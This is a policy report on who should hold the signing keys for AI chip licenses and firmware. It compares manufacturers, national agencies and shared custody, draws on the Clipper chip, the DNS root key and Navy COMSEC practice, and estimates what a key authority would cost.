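Nvidia has taken a firmer position on remote disabling. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, but an attacker who destroyed the license key or cut off the licensing service would indeed stop legitimate chips too. To reduce this risk, Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several locations and issuing licenses that last for days.

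### The case for the manufacturer

The simplest choice is to let the manufacturer hold every key except the chips' own. It already holds the firmware key, keeps the list of chip identities and runs the servers that distribute updates. It also understands the hardware and can respond quickly to a flaw. Giving the license key to somebody else would create another target for thieves. In the firmware design, doing so also wouldn't restrain the manufacturer, which could sign firmware that doesn't require the regulator's license.

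The main argument against this is that a chipmaker has an interest in keeping its customers happy. Petrie says manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a license, because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. Under that proposal, the regulator would sign the licenses and the manufacturer would only distribute them. This would prevent the manufacturer from approving a license by accident, but the regulator would still have to trust the manufacturer with the firmware key.

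### The case for a national agency

A government agency can have legal authority to shut down a company's data center, which is a serious use of power. A court can review the agency's decisions, and a legislature can change its rules. An agency can also inspect data centers, prosecute people who lie on applications, and act on secret intelligence about smuggling. In the United States, the Commerce Department already decides which advanced chips companies may export, and NSA has decades of experience guarding keys, including under two-person integrity.

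An agency may still manage the keys badly. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has extremely constrained resources, according to Transformer. Foreign buyers would also need another government's permission to keep using chips they had paid for, which might lead them to buy from someone else.

#### The Clipper chip

The U.S. government tried something similar in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let the government decrypt them with legal authorization. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the stated aim was to improve the privacy of calls "while meeting the legitimate needs of law enforcement."

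NSA developed the system, and the government split each chip's key between two "escrow agents." These were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury Department. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. An officer from each agent brought a random value to the facility that programmed the chips. Bellovin (1994), in *a bit more information on key escrow*, forwarded this detail from Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University.
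2. Staff programmed the chips in batches with representatives of both agents in control, as the *Handbook of Information Security Management* describes. Each chip received a unique 80-bit key, which was the result of combining two 80-bit components bit by bit.
3. Each agent stored one of the components in encrypted form.
4. During a call, the chip sent a copy of the key for that call, encrypted under the chip's unique key. It encrypted this again under a "family key" that all the chips shared.
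5. To listen in, investigators had to get both components through an official process and combine them. NIST described this as the only known way to recover the key for a call.

This is the simple splitting method from the Alice and Bob example. It protected the key only in storage, because the complete key existed in the programming facility and again whenever investigators combined the components.

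The two agents also weren't very independent. They belonged to different departments, but both departments answered to the President. The government seems to have recognized the problem, because NIST told the Senate that a working group was considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments.

Few cost figures are public. According to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, an unprogrammed chip initially cost $16 and a programmed one $26, so programming added $10 per chip. A mailing-list message by NetSurfer (1994) gives an estimate of about $6 million a year for the two escrow centers but no source for it, so the estimate may not be official.

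The message also describes a calculation by Steve Walker, president of a computer security company. He assumed that investigators tapped about 5,000 of the country's 500 million phones each year, or 0.001 percent. If they tapped the same share of 250,000 Clipper phones, they would need the escrowed keys for 2.5 phones a year, at $2.4 million each. The calculation assumes that criminals were as likely as anyone else to own a Clipper phone, but they would probably have been less likely, since the government had announced that it could listen in.

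Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed the Clipper standard, according to the Federal Register notice (1994). Their objections included the threat to privacy, the secret cipher and the effect on American companies' competitiveness. The government approved the standard anyway in February 1994. Researchers found a flaw that could let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Clipper was defunct by 1996.

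Despite its differences from AI chip licensing, Clipper is evidence that splitting keys between two parts of one government may not satisfy people who distrust that government. Clipper was voluntary, so customers could buy something else, whereas buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives and a government might make licensing compulsory. Clipper's keys were also more sensitive in one way, because they gave access to private conversations, while a license key doesn't reveal what a chip is computing.

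### The case for several holders

If several organizations have to cooperate to sign a license, stealing one organization's key isn't enough to forge one. Without the others, a government can't secretly license its own chips and a company can't grant a license as a favor to a customer. This may be the only arrangement that rival states would accept, because each could hold a share of the signing key.

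Organizations can share signing authority in two ways. In the first, each organization has its own signing key, and the chip checks for enough separate signatures. Petrie suggests that licenses might need signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. In the second, called threshold signing, the organizations hold shares of a single private key, so the chip needs only one public key.

Threshold signing makes it easier to change the holders, since the current holders can create new shares without changing the public key in the chips. But the old shares still work together, so former holders could also produce signatures if enough of them keep their shares.

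Choosing how many holders must sign each license is difficult because the chips stop working if no license is signed. If k of n holders must sign, a thief needs k key shares, but n − k + 1 holders can block all licenses by refusing.

| Arrangement | Shares a thief needs | Holders who can stop every chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
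| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |

Requiring all three holders to sign protects well against theft, but it also lets any one of them shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Signing could fail by accident too. If each holder has an independent 5 percent chance of being unreachable when licenses are due, signing has about a 14 percent chance of failing when all three are needed (1 − 0.95^3), but only about a 0.7 percent chance when two are enough. In a political crisis, the failures probably wouldn't be independent.

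The same method could reduce the manufacturer's power over firmware. A chip could require signatures from both the manufacturer and a regulator. But the regulator's signature would add little unless the regulator had carefully inspected the code for backdoors.

#### The internet's root key

The root signing key of the Domain Name System (DNS) already has holders of this kind. DNS converts names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Signatures let a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, check that the answers are genuine, and the chain of signatures starts with this one key.

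A subsidiary of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, operates the root key. It keeps the key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a private key without releasing it. The subsidiary has two secure facilities, in Virginia and California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part before a module can use the key. The officers come from several countries and can't be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the DNS.

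The officers meet for public ceremonies, usually four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. They insert their credentials one at a time and must stay while the module is active. The published policy sets the PIN for every smartcard to 11223344, so the officers' control depends on the physical keys to the safe deposit boxes that contain the credentials.

The root key's backup copies are encrypted, and a separate group of seven people from outside the operating organizations holds shares of the key that decrypts them. Any five of them can reconstruct that key. Once a year, each has to prove that they still have their share. Like a COMSEC inventory, this check can't detect whether a share has been copied.

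At a typical ceremony, the root key signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months. Verisign then does the everyday signing without the officers. Chip licenses might need something similar, because a group of people can't meet to approve each of 23,000 licenses a second. The group could instead approve a temporary license key each quarter, and chips could check both the group's signature on that key and the key's signature on each license. But whoever had the temporary key could license any chip until the key expired, so the group would choose who issued licenses without approving each one.

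The officers' control over the root key is also limited. If they can't attend and there isn't time to reschedule, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets the operator drill open the safe deposit boxes and sign without them. Staff must film this. The officers make misuse harder to hide, but they can't physically stop the operator. Both facilities are in the United States, which a rival government might not accept for a key that could shut down its AI chips.

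The operator can also prepare extra signatures in advance if it expects a long disruption. It added this option to the policy in April 2020, probably because of the pandemic. A regulator could do the same with licenses in Petrie's firmware design, though anyone who stole the reserve licenses for their own chips could keep running those chips. This wouldn't work in the embedded design, because nobody can sign a random number before the chip has generated it.

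Root key officers check that a routine procedure is done correctly, and everyone can see the result. People who controlled chip licenses would instead have to decide whether particular companies or countries may use their chips, sometimes based on secret evidence. The root key's record is weak evidence of whether an international group could agree on such decisions.

#### Changing the root key in 2026

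The DNS root key has changed only twice. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* recounts that the operator postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018. In 2023 the operator generated a new key for the second change, then dropped that key because of a problem with support for the hardware.

The operator generated another key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, many resolvers can learn a new key automatically by watching for it in the DNS, signed by the old key, and trusting it after about 30 days. The operator nevertheless waited 21 months before using the 2024 key, which gave people time to update other systems.

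The new key took over on October 11, 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned but that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. The operator plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and remove it in March.

The whole process will have taken almost three years, even though nobody is known to have stolen the key. IANA plans to change the root key about every three years from now on and to publish each replacement about two years early, so that one is ready if a change becomes urgent. Chips that could store a second public key could have a replacement ready in the same way. As with the fleet's August canister, the spare private key would be useless if whoever stole the first one could also reach it.

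## Which COMSEC practices suit chip governance keys

No published proposal for governing AI chips appears to use EKMS or KMI as a model, though the policy literature is large and one could exist. Writers have drawn on other models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and argued that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, compared operating licenses for chips with the product licenses that unlock commercial software (CNAS (2024)). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests compliance bodies modeled on the regional registries that assign internet addresses.

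The comparison with COMSEC is therefore this report's own. It relies on the Navy's written rules and on chip designs that nobody has deployed, so most of the judgments below are inferences.

### Keys that travel and keys that stay

The forty ships can talk to each other only if every ship's radio has the voice key. A new edition each month makes 480 canisters a year, and each canister is a secret that somebody has to carry, store, count and burn. A license signing key works even if only one organization has it, so the authority might keep three copies, one in use and two as backups, and almost never move them.

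The authority sends out licenses, which don't need to be secret. Each one works for only one chip, and editing it would invalidate its signature.

Licenses can therefore travel by any route, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions delivery on a physical drive, which nobody would have to guard. If the drive gets lost, the authority can send the same file again.

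Most of the daily work of COMSEC has no counterpart in holding chip governance keys. Couriers, double wrappers, fill devices, hand receipts and the burning of key tape all exist because secret keys have to reach their users. The practices that apply to chip governance keys are those that protect the few places where NSA makes keys.

There are two exceptions. Each chip's identity key is secret, but the chip can generate it internally, so nobody has to deliver it. The secret keys that Petrie would build into some circuits would need COMSEC-style handling.

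| COMSEC practice | Does it suit chip governance keys? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separated ordering and generation | Yes, more strictly than in COMSEC | Whoever operates the signing device shouldn't decide who gets a license |
| Two-person control | Yes, for rare and powerful acts | A few rooms need it instead of hundreds of safes, but people can't review every license |
| Serial accounting | Yes, but for signatures | Three copies of a key are easy to count, and a thief can misuse one without removing it |
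| Short cryptoperiods | For licenses and temporary keys, but not for the top key | Every chip has to learn the new public key |
| Encrypted delivery | Mostly unnecessary | Licenses aren't secret, though backup copies of the private key are |
| Audits | Yes, with auditors from outside | One mistake affects every customer, and some customers won't trust the owner's own auditors |
| Emergency replacement | Yes, but chip designers have to provide for it in advance | Nobody can load a new public key into a chip that has no place for one |

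### Separating the decision from the signature

Suppose a cloud company asks for licenses for 5,000 chips. One office checks the company's identity and the chips' claimed location. A different office runs the signing device, which accepts only requests that the first office has signed, so a corrupt operator there can't use it to sign unapproved requests. A corrupt official in the first office can still approve a bad request, but doing so leaves a record.

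Software can enforce the same division. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about organizations that issue certificates, describes splitting the work between two programs. One checks the request against policy and produces a signed authorization, and the other holds the private key and signs. Staff can then change the policy without verifying the key-holding program again.

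The deciding office doesn't have to be a regulator. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent contribute a special currency for or against its continued operation. A formula that favors broad support over wealth then determines whether the agent gets a signed compute license for the next period. The signing office could work the same way whether a regulator or this formula made the decision.

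In COMSEC this separation breaks down in the field, where a commander may need a new key immediately and have no link to shore. A chip authority can maintain it if licenses last for days, because it then has time to send a request through two offices.

### Two people, or two devices

Two-person control makes sense for creating the signing key, backing it up, approving a temporary key and changing the rules under which the device signs. These tasks might come up a few dozen times a year, so the authority could staff them with well-trained people who actually watch each other. The 62 signatures needed to destroy one canister of tape are an example of what to avoid.

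When a hardware security module holds the key, nobody can photograph it, so the second person's job is to stop someone from getting the device to sign the wrong thing. The authority could configure the device to sign only after several officials approve. But *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that the device still holds the complete key, so an attacker who gains unauthorized use of that one device can bypass all of the officials. There are practical attacks on the command interfaces of such devices.

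Threshold signing removes that weakness but is harder to buy. According to *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), the firmware in commodity security modules doesn't implement the partial signatures that threshold signing requires. The simplest alternative is for the chip to check several ordinary signatures, each from a module in a different building. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for people who sign an AI system's safety rules, in which each signer has their own USB device and the private key never leaves it.

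### Short lifetimes and chips without clocks

A chip system has two lifetimes to choose, one for the license and one for the key that signs it.

The license's lifetime determines how long a chip can run after the authority decides to stop it. *Technical Options* gives the example of a three-month license, which lets an owner ignore a new rule for three months. Daily licenses would cut that to a day but give operators more work and make outages more dangerous.

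The obvious way to manage the licensing key is a hierarchy like the internet's, in which a root key authorizes temporary ones. Carmakers use a similar hierarchy for vehicle software, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026). If the authority changed its licensing key every three months, a stolen key would expire within that time.

Short key lifetimes work against smugglers only if chips can track the date. Petrie's designs count clock cycles or operations, and a chip that only counts cycles can't detect that a key expired last March. Legitimate chips could detect this from a number that rises with each new license. But a smuggler who had stolen the March key would never load a license with a higher number, so his chips would accept that key forever. *Technical Options* lists a reliable real-time clock among the features its guarantee processor should ideally have.

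### What one stolen key would expose

On the net that carries 1,000 messages a day, a stolen 30-day key exposes up to 30,000 messages. The thief can't read messages sent after the ships change keys.

A license signing key reveals no messages, past or future. The key's value to a thief depends on how many unlicensed chips he has. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. Running 10,000 chips for a year uses 87.6 million chip-hours, worth about $175 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, which could afford a very large bribe for the key.

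The thief could also sell licenses to other smugglers or publish the license key. The owners of all one million chips that trust the key could then ignore the authority from that point on, whereas the harm from a published traffic key lasts only a day or two.

| | Stolen traffic key | Stolen license signing key |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gains | Up to 30,000 messages, plus the chance to send false ones | Unlimited licenses for any chip that trusts the key |
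| Effect on the past | He can read what he has recorded | None |
| What limits the loss | The cryptoperiod and the traffic on one net | The number of chips he can reach and how long they last |
| What ends it | Forty ships load another key | Every chip stops accepting the old key |
| Value after replacement | Old recordings remain readable | None, except on chips that missed the replacement |

Walker's customers were happy to buy expired keys, but nobody would pay for an expired license key if every chip rejected it. Replacing license keys is therefore much more valuable than replacing COMSEC keys, though also much harder.

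### Replacing a key that is part of the silicon

The embedded design stores the public key in mask ROM, memory that the factory sets permanently when it prints the circuits, so changing the key requires making a new chip. Petrie chose this because writing the key after manufacture would allow mistakes or sabotage.

If the private key is stolen and the chips trust no other key, the thief can keep running chips whether or not the authority keeps signing with the stolen key. If the authority stops signing, only legitimate customers' chips halt.

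Replacing the hardware would be expensive and slow. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, replacing a million chips would cost $30 billion, about 32 times KMI's estimated lifetime cost in 2024 dollars. If each batch of 100,000 chips had its own key, the theft of one key would still mean replacing $3 billion of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take four years to become sufficiently widespread after the research was finished. A new key wouldn't need the research, but the old chips would still have to wear out.

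A better approach is to design the system to survive the theft of one key. In *Technical Options*, an update signed by enough approved signers can change the list of signers. Suppose updates and licenses both need five of seven signatures and somebody steals one key. The thief can't authorize either one alone, and the other six holders can approve an update that replaces the stolen key.

This requires storing the list in memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that standard storage on current chips nearly meets the requirements for such memory, but that governance would need more frequent rewriting and stricter security. An attacker with a laboratory could also rewrite this memory, a risk that hardwiring avoids. A reasonable compromise might be to hardwire several top keys, require agreement from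 most of them to authorize anything, and use temporary keys for daily work.

### Accounting for signatures

A COMSEC inventory checks whether every canister of key material is where it should be. The same check on three copies of a signing key would take a few minutes and show very little, because a corrupt operator could sign a license for a smuggler without removing any of the copies from their modules. Each signature therefore needs its own serial number and receipt.

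A log for this could work as follows:

1. The deciding office signs an authorization that lists the chips, the allowance for each and an approval number.
2. The signing device checks the authorization and adds one to an internal counter that nobody can turn back. It puts the new number in the license and signs it.
3. The device creates a log entry with the counter value, time, chip, allowance, approval number and a fingerprint of the license. It signs this entry with a separate key.
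4. Several outside organizations store the entry and sign a receipt. The device releases the license only after enough receipts arrive.
5. Every day, auditors compare the number of licenses approved, the change in the counter and the number of log entries.

If the deciding office approved 1,000,000 licenses and the log has 1,000,000 entries, but the signature counter rose by 1,000,004, someone has to explain the four extra signatures. This daily check is like the COMSEC comparison between an account's database and the central one, except that it would take seconds and nobody would have to open a safe.

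The fingerprint is the output of a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely. To stop anyone from rewriting the log later, each entry can include the fingerprint of everything before it:

h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

Here H is the hash function and h_n is the fingerprint after entry n. If somebody alters entry 500, every fingerprint from h_500 onward changes and no longer matches the copies that outsiders hold. The fingerprints serve the same purpose as the line that Navy managers draw under the last transaction of the year, but there is one after every entry.

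Even two billion licenses a day would be manageable to log. At 200 bytes each, the entries would take up 400 gigabytes. A computer can pair up the entries' fingerprints, take the fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until one remains. Two billion entries need 31 rounds (2^31 is about 2.1 billion), so proving that a license is in that day's log takes 31 fingerprints, or about one kilobyte. The authority could publish the final fingerprint and show the entries only to auditors, because customers may not want competitors to know how many chips they run.

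#### What the log would miss

The log depends on the counter, which runs only in the authority's own devices. If a thief extracts the private key and signs on his own computer, the counter won't advance and the log won't reveal the signature. *Technical Options* makes the same point about firmware updates. A signature proves that a party signed an update, but proving that the party didn't sign one would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key. The authority would therefore need a short, complete list of those devices, so the COMSEC practice of keeping an inventory is still somewhat useful.

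Inspectors could also look for forged licenses on the chips themselves. If 1 percent of the chips in a data center were running on licenses missing from the log, a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). But the smuggler's chips are probably in a building that inspectors don't know about.

In the strongest version, the chip would refuse any license without receipts from the log's keepers, so a thief would need the keepers' keys as well as the authority's. This is in effect shared signing, and it has the same drawback, since legitimate chips would stop if enough keepers went offline or refused to cooperate.

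### Whether foreign buyers would trust it

A company in Germany that buys 10,000 licensed chips is buying machines that stop working if an office abroad stops signing their licenses. The company and the German government will want to know that the office can't cut them off in a trade dispute and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

Following COMSEC practice would leave both questions unanswered. Every Navy incident report is classified, and so are the details of KMI's security tests. An authority that copied this secrecy could lose its key without its customers finding out. Secrecy makes some sense for radio keys, since the details of a radio net can reveal who is operating where. A license authority would benefit much less from it, and could publish nearly all of its procedures, withholding only things like alarm layouts and open smuggling investigations.

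Foreign reluctance could cause governance through hardware to fail. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the main limit on this approach is adoption, not technical feasibility. American drafters also seem to have noticed the problem. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that a draft chip security bill avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

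#### Shared custody

The first reply is to give other countries some of the keys. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how this might work. Changes to the rules that chips enforce would need signatures from every approving state, so any of them could veto a change. A majority could extend the current rules when they expire, so one state couldn't stop all the chips by refusing to sign. For operating licenses, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of them would have to agree to withhold their signatures to disable a chip.

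That last arrangement would reassure the German company, but it would undermine export controls. If the United States refused to license smuggled chips, any other state on the list could license them instead. Theft also gets easier, because the thief can pick the worst-guarded key. If each of five states had an independent 2 percent chance of losing its key to a thief in a given year, the chance that a thief could issue licenses would be 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98^5). If a license required three of the five keys, the chance would be about 0.008 percent. The designers have to decide whether they are more worried about unauthorized chips running or authorized ones stopping, and the participating states probably won't agree on that.

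Shared custody has one practical advantage for suspicious governments. If the chip checks separate signatures, each state can keep its key in a device that it chose, inspected and guards itself, so none has to trust an American facility to store it.

#### Public ceremonies

The second reply is to do the sensitive work in front of witnesses, as the operator of the internet's root key does. Foreign engineers could watch the authority create a key and write down the public half themselves, then later compare their copy with the public key in their chips. They could also see the log's final fingerprint for each day.

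A ceremony is good evidence of what happened in the room, but it can't show that the security module has no hidden flaw or that the chip has no undisclosed second public key. Checking for those requires open designs. Petrie and colleagues say their system would have to be fully open source and auditable for all parties to trust it, and *Technical Options* suggests comparing the published design with physical scans of randomly selected chips.

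Ceremonies also don't address a buyer's fear of being cut off, since an authority can refuse licenses in full public view. A buyer would want a legal right to notice and appeal, plus licenses that last long enough to keep the chips running during an appeal. *International Security Applications* also suggests a baseline of computing that nobody can revoke, for example on small clusters. *Technical Options* warns that if such a fallback had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the users' cooperation.

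Shared custody is a more convincing reply than allowing visitors, because it changes what the authority can do as well as what outsiders can see. Close allies might accept less than shared custody. Many already use GPS receivers that depend on American keys, although those receivers still work, less securely, without them. A rival power would probably not accept a single national authority, however many visitors that authority allowed. Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find any third party that all the major powers would trust.

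### What a key authority might cost

A chip key authority has two jobs that require very different resources. Guarding the signing keys takes a few secure rooms and a small number of very reliable people. Serving licenses takes software, computers and staff to deal with customers.

The estimate below covers ten years in 2024 dollars, without discounting. Both cases assume a million chips in service throughout. Every price and staffing level is an assumption, not a quoted or published figure, except for the software cost in the high case.

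The low case uses the firmware design, with one license per chip per week and 1,000 customers. The high case uses the embedded design, with two billion licenses a day (about 23,000 signatures a second) and 10,000 customers. (Over five years it would be 3.65 trillion licenses. Petrie prints a total about ten times as high from the same assumptions, apparently an arithmetic slip.)

| Guarding the signing keys | Low case | High case |
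|---|---|---|
| Building secure sites | 2 at $2 million: $4 million | 5 at $20 million: $100 million |
| Running the sites | $0.5 million per site per year: $10 million | $3 million per site per year: $150 million |
| Security modules, replaced once | 8 at $50,000: $0.8 million | 50 at $100,000: $10 million |
| Staff | 12 people at $200,000 a year: $24 million | 100 people at $300,000 a year: $300 million |
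| Audits and ceremonies | $0.5 million a year: $5 million | $5 million a year: $50 million |
| **Ten-year total** | **$44 million** | **$610 million** |

| Serving licenses | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the software | $20 million | $750 million, the same as KMI |
| Maintaining it, at 10 percent of that a year | $20 million | $750 million |
| Customer checks and support | 1 person per 50 customers at $150,000 a year: $30 million | 1 person per 20 customers at $200,000 a year: $1 billion |
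| Modules for everyday signing, replaced once | 4 at $50,000: $0.4 million | 141 at $100,000: $28 million |
| Servers, network and log storage | $1 million a year: $10 million | $10 million a year: $100 million |
| **Ten-year total** | **$80 million** | **$2.6 billion** |

The estimate of 141 modules is based on the assumptions that each module makes 2,000 signatures a second, that peak load is four times the average, and that each of three sites could handle the full load alone.

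Together the two jobs cost between about $124 million and $3.2 billion, or $12 to $324 per chip per year. At the high end, $324 is about 1 percent of an assumed $30,000 chip price. Neither estimate includes chip changes, data center inspections, reviews of the manufacturer's firmware, or the cost to customers of late licenses.

Serving costs about twice as much as guarding in the low case and four times as much in the high case. An authority could therefore spend generously on guarding. Doubling the guarding budget in the low case would add about $4 per chip per year, which seems cheap for protecting a key that a million chips rely on.

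#### Where KMI's cost is useful

KMI's cost is relevant only to the software for serving licenses. A license service needs its own versions of most of the functions the Department of Defense wanted from KMI, such as web-based ordering, enrollment and accounting. KMI's estimated acquisition cost was $467.1 million in 2005 dollars, or about $750 million in 2024 dollars, which is the figure in the high case.

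It's probably too high for this purpose. NSA had to deliver secret keys of many types over several networks, some of them classified, to equipment that was sometimes decades old. A license service sends out one kind of small public file. If chipmakers distributed the licenses, as Petrie suggests, the authority would have even less to build. But KMI never had to make 23,000 signatures a second.

The low case depends most on the software figure. Using KMI's cost for software, with maintenance still at 10 percent, would raise the ten-year total from $124 million to about $1.6 billion. KMI's estimate is of little use for pricing the protection of a few keys, because it doesn't separate out the cost of NSA's vaults or their staff.
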